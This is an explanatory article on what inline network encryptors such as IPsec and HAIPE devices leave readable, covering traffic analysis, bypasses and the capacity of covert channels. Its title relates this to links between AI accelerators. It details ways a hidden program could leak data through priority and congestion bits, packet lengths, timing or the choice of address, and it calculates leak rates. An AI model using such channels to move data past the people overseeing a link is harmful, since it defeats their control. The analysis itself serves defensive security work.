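# Plaintext bypass and traffic analysis in inline encryptors, and what gated AI accelerator links would leak

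## What encryption on a link hides and what it leaves visible

An inline encryptor is a device that sits on a communications link, encrypting outgoing traffic and decrypting incoming traffic. Much of its appeal is that nobody has to change the computers at either end. An army can put one between a base and a leased line, and a company can use a pair to join two offices across the public internet. The device hides the content of the traffic, but an outsider with access to the line can still see how much passes, when, and in what sizes. Some of the delivery instructions must also stay readable so that the network beyond the device can deliver the traffic.

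Engineers have had to decide how much of this leakage to tolerate on military circuits, on the internet and in data centres. They now face the same decision on the links between AI accelerators, the chips (such as GPUs) that do the arithmetic of AI training and inference. They would face it again if those links were fitted with a proposed "guarantee processor", an auditable chip that checks whether people use accelerators within agreed rules.

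By military convention, the plaintext side of an encryptor is called red and the ciphertext side black. *Security Architecture for the Internet Protocol* (Kent and Seo, 2005), the base document of the internet's packet encryption standard IPsec, calls the same two sides protected and unprotected. An adversary listening on the black side may learn a lot without attacking the cipher, by using traffic analysis, which means inferring something about encrypted traffic from its endpoints, sizes, timing and volume. Boak (1973), lecturing at the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave the example of a government planning a secret operation in a remote place. Messages to and from that place surge, and noticing the surge is enough to put the other side on its guard.

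### One packet, from red to black and back

Suppose two offices are on a phone call, and each has a tunnel encryptor between its own network and the internet. *Quality of Service (QoS) Signaling in a Nested Virtual Private Network* (Baker and Bose, 2007) uses the example of G.711, a common way of digitising speech, which produces 160 bytes of sound every 20 milliseconds. Adding 40 bytes of headers to each 160 bytes of sound makes fifty 200-byte packets a second.

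One of these packets arrives at the red interface of the first encryptor. The device looks up the packet's headers in a policy table, for which Kent and Seo allow three outcomes: discard the packet, protect it, or let it through unencrypted. If the policy is to protect it, the device finds the remote encryptor that serves the destination and checks that it shares a security association (an agreed set of keys and algorithms) with that encryptor. It then encrypts the whole packet, including the original headers, and adds a new IP header with the addresses of the two encryptors instead of the two phones. Finally, it sends the result out of its black interface.

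The wrapping follows a format called ESP. *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Kent, 2005) defines each field, and the sizes of some fields depend on the cipher. With an 8-byte initialisation vector (a starting value for the cipher) and a 16-byte integrity check, both common choices, the 200-byte voice packet grows to 256 bytes.

| Part of the packet on the black side | Bytes | Readable? | What an observer learns |
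|---|---|---|---|
| Outer addresses | 8 | Yes | Which two encryptors are exchanging traffic |
| Priority and congestion bits | 1 | Yes | How urgent the traffic is |
| Rest of the outer IP header | 11 | Yes | The packet's total length, among other things |
| Security association number | 4 | Yes | Which packets share a set of keys |
| Sequence number | 4 | Yes | How many packets have gone before |
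| Initialisation vector | 8 | Yes | Nothing about the content |
| Original packet, with its headers | 200 | No | |
| Padding and trailer | 4 | No | |
| Integrity check | 16 | Yes | Nothing about the content |

An outside observer can identify the two offices from the addresses, but not who in them is calling whom. Baker and Bose describe the sites as looking like two machines exchanging data, with the hosts behind them hidden.

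An observer who knows the format can estimate the length of the data inside a packet to within a few bytes, because the overhead is constant and, unless someone configures extra padding, ESP only rounds up to the next multiple of four bytes. A 256-byte packet, for example, contains between 199 and 202 bytes of data. The sequence number rises by one with every packet, so an observer who catches two packets an hour apart can work out how many passed in between on that association. ESP also leaves the timing unchanged. A stream of equal-length packets, one every 20 milliseconds, is recognisably a phone call. If the phones save bandwidth by sending nothing while the speaker pauses, the observer can also tell who is talking and when.

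That is easy with one call in the tunnel and much harder with five hundred. Kent makes the same point, promising only "limited" traffic-flow confidentiality, which means hiding the size, timing and volume of traffic. This protection generally works only where the tunnel conceals the true source and destination, and where enough traffic, real or dummy, flows between the two encryptors to cover any individual stream.

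At the far end, the second encryptor verifies the integrity check, decrypts the packet, discards the outer header and forwards the original packet on its red side. By default it ignores any changes made to the outer priority bits along the way, but it treats congestion marks differently. If a router on the path marked the outer packet for congestion, and the inner packet's bits indicate that its endpoints support such marks, the device copies the mark to the inner packet, which passes a small amount of information from black to red as well.

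### Why some fields stay readable

Routers on the black network have no keys, so whatever they need must be in the outer header. They need the destination address, and they need to know which packets to send first when a link is crowded. Uneven delay degrades voice calls, so routers often put voice packets in a queue that they always empty before the others, which shifts the delay to traffic that can tolerate it. They identify voice packets by the DSCP (Differentiated Services Code Point), six header bits that indicate how to prioritise a packet. If the encryptor leaves those bits only inside the ciphertext, routers can't read them, and voice packets wait in the same queue as file transfers.

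Two more bits carry Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), which routers use to report congestion without dropping packets. Routers must be able to read and change these bits, so the encryptor cannot encrypt them. It also cannot include them in the integrity check, because a legitimate change would look like tampering.

In Kent and Seo's design, the encryptor copies both fields from the inner header to the outer one by default. It creates new values for nearly everything else in the outer IPv4 header, including the packet identifier, length, hop counter and addresses. An administrator can also have it copy the one-bit flag that forbids routers to fragment the packet, but it never copies header options. It usually copies eight bits per packet in total. HAIPE, the US government's specification for IP encryptors, also allows the encryptor to copy two header fields.

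This kind of copying is a bypass, a deliberate path that carries chosen fields or messages across an encryptor unencrypted. Some bypasses carry whole messages. For example, some networks let an application reserve capacity in advance, and the routers that hold the capacity must be able to read the reservation request. Baker and Bose therefore include reservation messages on a bypass path in their list of what passes between the plaintext and ciphertext sides of their encryptor, along with the encrypted packets, control information for setting up keys, and "precious little else".

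### Bypasses, side channels and covert channels

The phone call leaks information in two ways. Its priority bits are deliberately left readable so that routers can identify urgent traffic, but an eavesdropper can read them too and infer that the traffic is probably voice. The call's 20-millisecond rhythm reveals the same thing through a side channel, an observable effect that reveals information nobody is trying to send. An administrator who blanks the priority bits to hide phone calls therefore gains little while the rhythm remains.

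Someone on the red side who wants to leak a password could use a program on an office computer to spell it out in the priority bits of its packets, six bits at a time, or to encode it in packet lengths or the gaps between packets. A covert channel is a path that a cooperating sender uses to pass information against the security policy. It may run over a bypass or over something that would be a side channel if the sender were not cooperating.

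In a side channel, the adversary only observes, and the victims are the people on the red side, who would stop the leak if they knew how. In a covert channel, the adversary also has a part inside the network, and the victim is whoever owns the network and set its policy. *Embedding Covert Channels into TCP/IP* (Murdoch and Lewis, 2005) calls the inside part Alice and the outside part Bob. Alice can alter packets that leave a machine inside the network, while Bob can only watch packets at the exit. Walter, the warden, inspects everything that leaves and tries to spot the message. Alice and Bob may be the same person, as in the paper's example of an attacker who gets a few minutes at a machine, installs a program that records keystrokes, and then wants the passwords to reach him outside without the owner noticing.

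Murdoch and Lewis study networks without an encryptor, where Alice can choose among many header fields, including the packet identifier, the initial sequence number of a TCP connection and the TCP timestamp. With a tunnel encryptor, she can use almost none of these, because Bob cannot read the inner packet and the outer header has a fresh identifier that she did not choose. She can still use the copied bits, the packet lengths and the timing.

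The distinction also changes what counts as a defence. Against a lone observer, it is enough that the visible features reveal nothing new. If every packet on a network has the same priority, copying the DSCP reveals nothing to that observer, but Alice can still signal through its six bits by setting values that the network never uses. Standards writers have worried about this even with the smaller ECN field. According to *Tunnelling of Explicit Congestion Notification*, a later internet standard, the original rules for ECN in tunnels were restrictive because of concern that someone at a secure site might toggle the field to signal to an outsider.

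Kent and Seo say that copying data from the protected side to the unprotected side is generally a covert channel, and they let an administrator replace the copied priority with a fixed value. Whether the replacement is worthwhile depends on how much information the channel could carry.

### The channel ceiling

A rough answer takes one multiplication:

*channel ceiling (bits per second) = packets per second × freely chosen bits per packet*

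If Alice controls the phone in the example, she can choose six DSCP bits in each of the 50 packets it sends per second, so she can leak at most 300 bits per second. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key takes less than a second to leak and a one-gigabyte file takes about ten months. The limit depends on the number of packets, not bytes. If the same speech is sent in half as many packets, each carrying twice as much audio, the limit falls to 150 bits per second.

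The true rate is lower, partly because a six-bit field does not give Alice six usable bits if Walter is watching. Murdoch and Lewis point out that a header field can carry a hidden message only if several of its possible values look plausible to the warden. Almost all operating systems of their time set the eight-bit field that now holds the DSCP and ECN bits to zero by default, so any other value stood out. If a network normally uses four priority classes, Alice can send only two bits per packet without standing out, which cuts her rate from 300 bits per second to 100.

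Even fields that look random can have structure. For instance, the OpenBSD operating system generated 32-bit initial sequence numbers in which one bit was always zero and another stayed the same for up to two hours.

Lost and reordered packets also reduce how much Alice can send, because she has to use some of her bits for error correction. Routers may also rewrite the DSCP at the boundary between two operators' networks, since the operators may use different codes. If Bob is listening beyond that boundary, he then reads the wrong values.

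The calculation bounds only the bits it counts, so a low ceiling for the copied fields does not mean a low ceiling for the whole encryptor. If Alice can also choose freely among 256 packet lengths, each packet carries eight more bits, and the ceiling for DSCP and length together is 700 bits per second. Timing needs a separate estimate, because the information lies in the gaps between packets and the amount depends on how precisely Bob can measure them.

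### Encryptors that never stop sending

Packet lengths and timing leak because a packet encryptor takes in one packet and, almost at once, sends out one slightly larger packet. Older military machines such as the KW-26, which encrypted teletypewriter traffic on point-to-point circuits, worked differently. The NSA began delivering the KW-26 in 1957 and eventually built about 15,000, by Boak's count. From the start, its specification required it to conceal the traffic pattern. *Securing Record Communications* (Klein, 2003), an NSA history of the machine, lists "traffic flow security" among the requirements and defines it as concealing the presence of valid messages.

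The KW-26 generated a key stream, a long run of unpredictable bits, and combined it with the plaintext one bit at a time. A full-period link encryptor does this continuously, even when nobody is sending anything. The plaintext is a constant signal during idle periods, but combining it with the key stream makes it look just as random as an encrypted message. Somebody tapping the line therefore can't tell busy periods from idle ones, so the surge in Boak's example would be hidden. The eavesdropper can still establish that the circuit exists, where its ends are and how fast it runs.

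This protection required the two machines to stay at the same place in the key stream, and on radio links an abrupt shift in path delay could put the receiver out of step. Klein describes an add-on box with a delay of up to 21 bits, which the operator adjusted back and forth until the text came out right. This worked about 90 percent of the time. Otherwise, the two stations had to arrange a restart. An earlier British machine, the 5-UCO, offered the same concealment but read its key from punched paper tape, and running it day and night used up what Klein calls "mountains" of tape. The KW-26 did not need key tape because it generated its key stream electronically from a punched card that operators changed daily.

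A dedicated circuit also needs no readable address, because the wire has only one other end, so a link encryptor can hide everything, including every header bit. Its main limitation is that a message crossing several links is decrypted at every relay station, and the owner must trust all of them. A packet encryptor can send traffic through routers that belong to strangers, but it leaves an outer header readable, and the pattern of its output traffic follows that of its input.

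A packet encryptor can imitate the old circuits by sending fixed-size packets at a constant rate, as constant-rate tunnels do. Like the circuits, the tunnel then uses its full bandwidth even when there is nothing to send. The encrypted phone call takes about 102 kilobits per second while it lasts and nothing afterwards, but a tunnel that hides whether the call is happening has to send 102 kilobits per second all day.

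## HAIPE: two header fields allowed across

HAIPE (High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor) is the NSA's specification for IP encryptors that protect classified traffic, and the name also refers to the devices. The Committee on National Security Systems' *National Policy Governing the Use of High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor (HAIPE)* (2007) required US government departments that needed IP encryptors for national security systems after September 2008 to buy only devices that complied with version 3 of the specification. The committee explained that the government was moving from dedicated circuits to shared packet networks, including commercial and foreign ones, and had to replace its old link encryptors as it did so.

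The specification is not public. The committee's policy contains definitions and a list of improvements, and refers readers to an NSA office for further guidance. Outsiders know about the bypass rules mostly from engineers who had to build networks around the devices. Manufacturers' data sheets add a little, as does the NSA's *Global Information Grid Information Assurance Capability/Technology Roadmap* (2004), a planning document marked "for official use only" that the National Security Archive at George Washington University later put online. These sources describe different versions of HAIPE, and some details may since have changed.

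### What may cross, and in which direction

The fullest public account is *Integrated Services Provisioning Across Cryptographic Boundaries*, a paper by Boeing engineers Brewer, Ayyagari and Foster for the 2006 MILCOM military communications conference. It reports that version 2.0 let an encryptor copy only one byte of the IPv4 header from red to black, the byte that holds the six DSCP bits and the two ECN bits. Only the two ECN bits could cross from black to red.

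Brewer and colleagues say the purpose was to minimise the plaintext crossing in either direction, to protect against threats such as traffic analysis and denial of service. They don't say which threat applies to which direction, but traffic analysis is mainly a reason to limit what goes out. Denial of service is a better reason to limit what comes in, since an attacker on the black network could otherwise send control messages straight into a red network.

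The engineers also wanted reservation messages to cross, so that applications could reserve capacity on the black network. They considered passing the messages through the encryptor in the clear, as Baker and Bose's design does, or carrying them on a separate control path. Either option would have needed NSA approval, and they expected the agency to object to the extra plaintext on the black network.

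Version 3.0 seems to have added a third field, the flow label. The Committee on National Security Systems lists among its improvements an enhanced bypass for differentiated service (the DSCP), congestion notification and flow labels. The flow label is a 20-bit field in IPv6 headers that a sender can use to mark packets that belong together. If each of five hundred phone calls in a tunnel had its own label and the encryptor copied it to the outer header, an observer could sort the packets back into separate calls, which copying the DSCP would not allow. The committee's list doesn't include the direction of the bypass or its default setting.

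The limit on inward traffic appears to have lasted longer. Elmasry, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *ECN-Based MBAC algorithm for use over HAIPE*, describe a system for HAIPE version 3.1 in which a red network uses congestion marks to decide whether to admit new traffic. They present it as a way to react to congestion without passing information from the black core to the red network, which would violate HAIPE requirements. They presumably mean information other than the congestion marks, which also come from the black core but which HAIPE already permits.

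Less is public about the current generation, version 4. The most detailed public description of its bypass rules appears to be the data sheet for Viasat's *KG-255X* (2025), a device that complies with version 4.2.5. The only entry under quality of service is "Type of service octet bypass". The type-of-service octet is the old name for the byte that holds the DSCP and ECN, the same byte that Brewer and colleagues described nearly twenty years earlier. The device supports IPv6, but the data sheet doesn't mention flow labels.

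### Padding and dummy packets

HAIPE devices provide some protection against traffic analysis. When the National Security Agency described their packet format in 2004, the encryptor added an average of 83 bytes to each packet, compared with 56 in the earlier example of a phone call over ordinary IPsec.

Part of the difference is padding. The encryptor pads each packet to a whole number of cipher blocks, which could be 4, 8 or 48 bytes long. With 48-byte blocks, an observer learns the length of the data only to within 48 bytes, rather than the 4 bytes of the IPsec example. A device could also add padding purely to disguise the length, but the 83-byte average does not include any of this extra padding.

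The format also allows dummy packets. A byte near the end of each packet is all ones if the packet is real and all zeros if it is a dummy. The encryptor encrypts this byte, so the receiving device can recognise a dummy but an eavesdropper can't. With enough dummies, a HAIPE could imitate the old link encryptors.

Other readable fields also reveal counts. The readable sequence number starts at a random value, so an observer can't tell from a single packet how many came before it. An observer who captures two packets can still count those sent between them, as with ordinary IPsec. Receivers ignore this number and use a separate, encrypted one to reject replayed packets. Another readable field includes the number of daily updates the current key has had, which shows roughly how long the key has been in use.

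How well the devices hide traffic in practice depends on how much padding operators add and how many dummy packets they send. The public documents contain no figures for either. In the NSA's roadmap, the section on traffic-flow security is only an editor's note promising the material in a future release.

The agency called encryption at the IP layer "somewhat susceptible" to traffic-flow analysis. It hoped to move the encryptors from the edge of a network into individual computers, but thought this would probably increase the risk. If each computer has its own encryptor, the outer address identifies the computer, and there is less other traffic to obscure its own.

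Its suggested remedy was to encrypt the HAIPE traffic again with a link encryptor. The link encryptor hides the outer headers and the traffic pattern on the line. The HAIPE encryption stays on at the relay stations, so their operators can read the outer headers but not the content.

Viasat's current sales literature lists no traffic-flow padding for the KG-255X. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE Software Features*, which covers optional features for another family of HAIPE devices, lists faster satellite connections, emergency erasure and intrusion detection, but nothing against traffic analysis. The devices may still have such measures, since manufacturers don't have to advertise every standard function. Traffic-flow security is sometimes advertised, though. Defense Advancement's *KG 142 Ethernet Data Encryptor*, a trade listing for an encryptor that works on Ethernet frames instead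 of IP packets, describes a tunnel mode that adds it.

### Reserving capacity without sending the request

The DSCP puts a packet in a better queue but doesn't guarantee it capacity, because urgent packets still compete with one another when too many arrive. An application that needs a guarantee can use the Resource Reservation Protocol (RSVP). The sender's request travels along the route to the receiver, and the receiver's answer returns through the same routers. As the answer passes, each router reserves the requested capacity if it has enough and refuses if it doesn't.

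HAIPE breaks this procedure in the middle. The encryptor treats the request like any other packet and encrypts it, so the black routers forward it without recognising it, and reserve nothing. According to the National Security Agency, the developers of TSAT, a planned military satellite system, proposed changing the encryptor so that it would combine several red requests into one black request. Brewer and colleagues found a way to leave the encryptor alone. Their black routers treat certain DSCP values as a cue to make reservations of their own:

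1. During mission planning, the network's operators set aside a group of DSCP values for traffic that needs a reservation. They configure the same group on the red and black sides. In the tests it had three values, which differed in how readily a router could drop the packet.
2. An application on the red side asks for a reservation. Its computer sends the request in a packet with one of the agreed values, and the encryptor encrypts the packet and copies the value to the outer header.
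3. The first black router is watching for those values in packets from that encryptor. It can't read the request, but it can read the outer addresses and so knows which two encryptors are involved.
4. The router consults a table, which every black router has, to find the router next to the destination encryptor. It sends that router a new reservation request, which the black routers can read.
5. The answer comes back from router to router. Each one reserves capacity for packets travelling between the two encryptors with the agreed values.
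6. Meanwhile the original request emerges from the second encryptor and reaches the receiver, whose answer returns encrypted. The red networks can then make their own reservation for the individual application.

All applications communicating between the same two sites share one black reservation. The black routers have no access to the amount of capacity each application requested, so the first router estimates how much to reserve. It starts with 10 percent of the capacity set aside for this class of traffic and checks the flow every five seconds. It requests another 10 percent if packets exceed the reservation and releases 10 percent if the flow falls far enough below it.

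The router can't detect the end of a reservation either. RSVP software on the red side repeats its messages every 20 to 30 seconds while a reservation is open, and those messages also have the agreed DSCP values. The router treats 100 seconds without a packet as a sign that the application has finished, and cancels the black reservation.

The ECN bits signal a capacity shortage in the other direction, from the black network to the red side. If the router requests more capacity and the black network rejects the request, the router starts marking the excess packets as having experienced congestion. The second encryptor copies the marks to the red side, where they show that the black network can't reserve enough capacity, and the response is left to the red side.

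Brewer and colleagues tested the scheme on seven Linux computers: two red clients, three black routers and two machines that imitated HAIPE devices using ordinary IPsec. The reservations worked, but the paper has no measurements of delay or loss.

The scheme gives an eavesdropper little new information. The black routers' requests are readable and indicate roughly how much reserved traffic flows between two sites, but anyone on that path could already have measured the traffic directly. More interestingly, HAIPE forbade reservation messages from crossing, yet the substance of one crossed anyway. The rule limits how many bits can cross per packet but can't limit what they mean, because the two sides can agree on a meaning in advance. A covert channel works the same way, except that here the network's owner made the agreement.

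### Sending control data through the choice of address

A similar problem arises with high-frequency (HF) radio, which armed forces use for long-distance communication and which can be as slow as 75 bits per second. STANAG 5066 is the NATO standard for sending data over HF radio. If an IP encryptor sits between the applications and the radio equipment, the server that runs the radio link receives only encrypted packets, but it still needs information about how urgent each one is, whether to resend it if it gets lost, and whether packets must arrive in order.

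*Providing Control Parameters for STANAG 5066 over UDP/IP through IP Crypto (S5066-APP9)* (2019), an experimental specification from the messaging software company Isode, encodes three settings in six bits. Four bits give the priority, and the other two indicate whether lost data should be resent and whether data should be delivered in order, for a total of 64 combinations. The simplest method is to put the six bits in the DSCP and let the encryptor copy them. But some encryptors don't copy the DSCP, and other equipment may change it before the packet reaches the encryptor.

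Isode therefore offers a second method, which doesn't use the DSCP. The red-side server has a range of 64 addresses, such as 192.168.0.0 to 192.168.0.63, and chooses one according to the six-bit number. A packet with priority 5 that needs resending if lost, but can arrive out of order, has the number 21, so the server uses 192.168.0.21. An administrator configures the encryptor in advance to match red addresses with black ones. The encryptor encrypts the red address, as usual, and writes the matching black address in the outer header. The radio server uses the black address to determine how to treat the packet.

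Isode acknowledges that configuring 64 black addresses would be a nuisance, but most networks would need only a few. Military messaging is the only current application that varies its priority, and it uses four values.

Isode's companion white paper, *Using IP Crypto over HF*, describes a "crypto bypass" from red to black as undesirable and presents both methods as ways to avoid one. They avoid one only if a bypass means a separate path around the encryptor. Both methods deliberately carry chosen information across the encryptor in readable form, and an observer who knows the address mapping learns the same six bits from the address as from the DSCP. If an administrator fixes the DSCP at one value to stop leaks but leaves such a mapping in place, those six bits still leak through the address.

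Address mapping can leak data even without Isode's arrangement, because any tunnel encryptor with several remote partners chooses the outer address according to the packet's destination. If a malicious program on the red side can send packets to 64 sites, each with its own encryptor, it can signal six bits per packet by choosing the destination site. With two sites it can signal one bit per packet, and with only one remote site it can signal none. No setting for header fields affects this channel.

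In Isode's design, a second encryptor between the radio server and the modem encrypts the six bits before they go out over the radio. It is there because the radio protocol has sensitive addresses of its own. Only the equipment between the two encryptors can read the bits. The NSA suggested the same layering. Layering reduces capacity; on a simulated 9,600-bit-per-second link, switching on IP encryption cut the share available for useful data from 93 to 87 percent. Isode prefers to use only the encryptor next to the modem, which performs better and avoids having to manage two.

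The radio server also has to signal the red side to slow down when the link is full and report which packets were delivered and which failed. Two ECN bits can't hold all of this, so Isode sends these messages through a data diode, which passes data in one direction only, or through a guard that checks them. Either device sits beside the encryptor, so the encryptor's limit on inward bits doesn't apply to it. Any calculation of how much could leak into such a network has to count that path separately.

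### The ceiling at one gigabit per second

The KG-255X's network ports run at up to 1 gigabit per second. A 1,500-byte packet contains 12,000 bits, so a full gigabit link carries about 83,000 such packets a second in each direction. At that rate, the channel can carry at most about 667 kilobits per second from red to black, where eight bits are copied per packet, and about 167 kilobits per second from black to red, where two are copied.

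The outward ceiling is only 1/1,500 of the link's capacity, but at that rate a one-gigabyte file could leak in three hours and twenty minutes. Leaking the same file through the priority bits of a single phone call would take ten months.

Faster hardware has raised the ceiling, though the rule has not changed. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *History of TACLANE Timeline* lists the first TACLANE encryptor at 10 megabits per second and later models at 100. The table repeats the calculation at those speeds with 1,500-byte packets. Its last column is for an encryptor that also copies the whole 20-bit flow label.

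| Link speed | Packets per second | Red to black, 8 bits | Black to red, 2 bits | Red to black with flow label, 28 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mb/s | 833 | 6.7 kb/s | 1.7 kb/s | 23 kb/s |
| 100 Mb/s | 8,333 | 67 kb/s | 17 kb/s | 233 kb/s |
| 1 Gb/s | 83,333 | 667 kb/s | 167 kb/s | 2,333 kb/s |

Small packets raise the ceiling further. The 200-byte voice packet from the earlier example grows to 283 bytes with HAIPE's average overhead. A gigabit link could carry about 440,000 of these a second. At the same eight bits per packet, the outward ceiling would be about 3.5 megabits per second.

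As with the phone call, a sender who wants to avoid notice would leak less. If a network normally uses four DSCP values and doesn't use ECN, the outward figure for large packets falls from 667 to 167 kilobits per second. The inward figure may also be too high. Ordinary IPsec passes on only whether a router has marked a packet for congestion, which is at most one bit per packet, or 83 kilobits per second. Whether HAIPE does the same isn't public.

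The inward channel can carry more than congestion reports. In *An IPsec Compatible Implementation of DBRA and IP-ABR*, a thesis sponsored by Raytheon, Sherwood Droz (2005) built two ways to send bandwidth instructions from a satellite system through an IPsec gateway. One uses the ECN bits as a signalling code. The other encodes messages by reordering packets, so it needs no readable header bits, and the calculation above does not cover it.

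An administrator can shrink the outward channel by controlling the DSCP. Stormshield's *Managing the DSCP field* is guidance for a commercial firewall that copies the field by default. It advises most users to keep that default because changing the value may disrupt traffic on an operator's network. Where high security is required, it suggests having the firewall change the value before the packet leaves.

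On a HAIPE network, forcing every packet to the same DSCP value would leave voice calls without priority and disable the Boeing scheme. A compromise is to permit only the values that the black network acts on. The Boeing scheme needs only two values to trigger reservations, one for reserved traffic and one for everything else, which amounts to one bit per packet. The DSCP could then leak at most 83 kilobits per second on the gigabit link, instead of 500. ECN is harder to restrict because routers need to change it in transit, and internet standards writers have disagreed about whether it should cross at all.

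## IPsec: accepting two readable bits per packet

In early 1999, internet standards writers advised against using ECN over IPsec tunnels. By 2005 they required every new IPsec encryptor to copy both ECN bits to the outer header, and gave administrators no setting to prevent it. HAIPE also lets these two bits cross.

The engineers argued this over in a 1999 draft and three standards in the RFC (Request for Comments) series: RFC 3168 (2001), RFC 4301 (2005) and RFC 6040 (2010). From 2001 onwards they acknowledged that the two bits could serve as a covert channel, but they came to think the benefits of ECN outweighed the risk.

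### What a congestion mark does

When packets reach a router faster than it can send them on, they wait in a queue. Without ECN, the router can only signal the problem by dropping packets. The sender eventually notices the loss, takes it as a sign of congestion and slows down, but it also has to send the lost data again. With ECN, the router can deliver both the warning and the packet. Floyd, Black and Ramakrishnan (1999), in *IPsec Interactions with ECN*, describe the steps for a TCP connection:

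1. The sender labels each packet as ECN-capable.
2. A router with a growing queue is about to drop a packet, but sees the label. It changes the field to "congestion experienced" and forwards the packet.
3. The receiver sees the mark and sets a flag in its next acknowledgement.
4. The sender sees the flag and slows down as if the packet had been lost. It then sets a flag of its own to confirm that it has reacted.

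An ECN warning can reach the sender before it would have detected a loss. *The Addition of ECN to IP* (Ramakrishnan, 2001; RFC 3168) cites experiments with short web transfers in which ECN made little difference to most transfers, but a small percentage took far longer without it.

In these two bits, 00 means that the endpoints don't support ECN, and 11 means that a router has reported congestion. Both 10 and 01 mean that the endpoints support ECN and no router has reported congestion yet. The main reason for having two such values was to let a sender check whether anyone on the path was erasing congestion reports.

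Routers have to change the field, so neither the encryption nor the integrity check covers it, and anyone on the path can alter it without causing the check to fail. Ramakrishnan points out that a false report of congestion is no worse for the sender than a dropped packet, and a malicious router can always drop packets. Erasing a real congestion mark is more serious, because the sender doesn't slow down and the congestion gets worse for everyone else.

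ECN is meant to carry information from a router in the middle of the network to the receiver, but the authentication in an IPsec tunnel is partly meant to stop anyone in the middle from sending the receiver information. Bob Briscoe of BT, who wrote *Tunnelling of Explicit Congestion Notification* (RFC 6040), calls the two goals "mutually incompatible".

### 1999 to 2001: off by default

Under the original IPsec rules, the first encryptor copied or mapped the priority byte, including what are now the ECN bits, to the outer header. The second encryptor discarded the outer header, so neither an attacker's changes to it nor a router's congestion marks could reach the red side. This was worse than having no ECN, because a router would mark a packet instead of dropping it, the second encryptor would discard the mark, and the sender would keep sending at full speed while the queue grew.

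Floyd and colleagues proposed two solutions and wanted to let administrators choose between them for each security association. In the "limited-functionality" option, the first encryptor always writes 00 in the outer header. Black routers then treat the packet as one that doesn't support ECN and drop it if they are congested. In the "full-functionality" option, the outer header shows that the packet is ECN-capable, and the second encryptor copies any congestion mark to the inner header. In the draft, they weigh the second option mainly against the risk of tampering.

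The same three engineers turned the proposal into RFC 3168, which applied it to all tunnels that wrap one IP packet in another, encrypted or not. Every tunnel had to offer the limited option and was supposed to offer the full one. ECN stayed off on IPsec tunnels unless an administrator turned it on. Ramakrishnan raised the possibility of a covert channel and recommended the limited option to anyone who needed to close it.

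Even with the full option, a malicious program on the red side could send at most 1.6 bits per packet, rather than two. If a red router had already marked a packet for congestion, the encryptor wrote 10 in the outer header instead of 11. That left three possible outer values, and the base-2 logarithm of three is about 1.6.

Some members of the IPsec working group wanted something simpler, such as a single ECN setting for the whole device. Ramakrishnan replied that old and new encryptors would have to work together as support for ECN spread, and a device with only one setting would then have to forbid ECN on all its tunnels. Several reviewers also disliked adding an item to the already complex negotiation between encryptors, but the item stayed in the standard as an optional feature.

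### 2005: always on

RFC 4301 removed the choice by requiring the encryptor to copy the whole field, including the value 11. A new key-exchange protocol, published at the same time, made this easier. Any two encryptors that complete the exchange follow the new rules, so the first can rely on the second to handle congestion marks properly.

The table shows the outer value that the first encryptor writes under each set of rules. The last row is calculated from the number of different outer values.

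| Inner field | RFC 3168, limited | RFC 3168, full | RFC 4301 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 (no ECN) | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 10 (ECN, no congestion) | 00 | 10 | 10 |
| 01 (ECN, no congestion) | 00 | 01 | 01 |
| 11 (congestion) | 00 | 10 | 11 |
| Most that can leak outward, bits per packet | 0 | 1.6 | 2 |

Briscoe says that the new architecture treated a covert channel of two bits per packet as "a manageable risk". Kent and Seo write that "controls are provided to manage the bandwidth", but the outward controls they describe are for other fields. Only the two-bit size of the ECN field limits its outward channel. According to Briscoe, Kent and Seo put simplicity ahead of "a tiny increment in security", especially since suppressing congestion reports could harm everyone's service.

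Administrators have more control over the DSCP and the Don't Fragment flag, the bit that forbids routers to split a packet. Each security association can have its own settings:

- **DSCP, outward.** Besides copying the value or fixing it, the encryptor can translate it using a table. A table can give several inner values the same outer value, which leaves a malicious program fewer to choose from.
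- **DSCP, inward.** Some devices let an administrator copy the outer value to the inner header instead of ignoring it, for networks that use different codes, but an attacker could then change the priority of packets on the red side.
- **Don't Fragment.** The encryptor can copy the flag from the inner header, always set it or always clear it. This applies only when both headers are IPv4.

If the encryptor copies all three fields, nine bits per packet cross from red to black. The main IPv6 header has no Don't Fragment flag, but it has a 20-bit flow label. Kent and Seo tell gateways not to copy the label because labels from different computers might collide. They don't give secrecy as a reason, but the rule also closes a much larger channel than ECN.

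A packet's priority can still leak when the outer DSCP is constant, because RFC 4301 also lets an administrator set up several security associations between the same two sites and have the encryptor choose one according to the inner DSCP. The association's number is readable on the black side. With four associations for four priorities, an observer can sort packets by that number, and a malicious program can signal two bits per packet by choosing each packet's priority. Isode's address mapping has a similar leak.

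### 2010: other tunnels follow

After 2005, non-IPsec tunnels still followed RFC 3168, which was stricter than the rules for IPsec tunnels. Briscoe calls this "a perverse outcome", because non-IPsec tunnels blocked a channel that IPsec tunnels left open. However, only RFC 3168's limited option blocked the channel, and the full option narrowed it. The restriction did little good, because anyone who can read the outer header of an unencrypted tunnel can usually read the inner one as well.

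The immediate reason for a new standard was pre-congestion notification, a scheme for deciding at the edge of a network whether to admit new traffic or cut off existing traffic. It relies on congestion marks that show the state of the whole path so far. If a tunnel entrance erased earlier marks from the outer header, the network would cut off more traffic than necessary. The scheme also needed to signal two levels of congestion, and its designers wanted to use 01 for the milder one.

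RFC 6040 extended RFC 4301's copying rule to all IP tunnels. A tunnel entrance may still write 00 if the exit can't handle congestion marks, but otherwise it should copy the congestion field. RFC 6040 also changed how the exit sets the field. Each cell in the table shows the field's value when the packet leaves the tunnel.

| Inner field | Outer 00 | Outer 10 | Outer 01 | Outer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
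| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 | Packet dropped (RFC 4301: 00) |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 01 (RFC 4301: 10) | 11 |
| 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The change in the second row widens the inward channel. Under RFC 4301, an outsider could alter the outer header to make a packet with an inner value of 10 emerge as either 10 or 11, which conveys one bit. Under RFC 6040, the packet can also emerge as 01, which raises the maximum to 1.6 bits. Briscoe asks tunnel exits to log combinations of inner and outer values that no legitimate router should produce, but the combinations used here are not among them.

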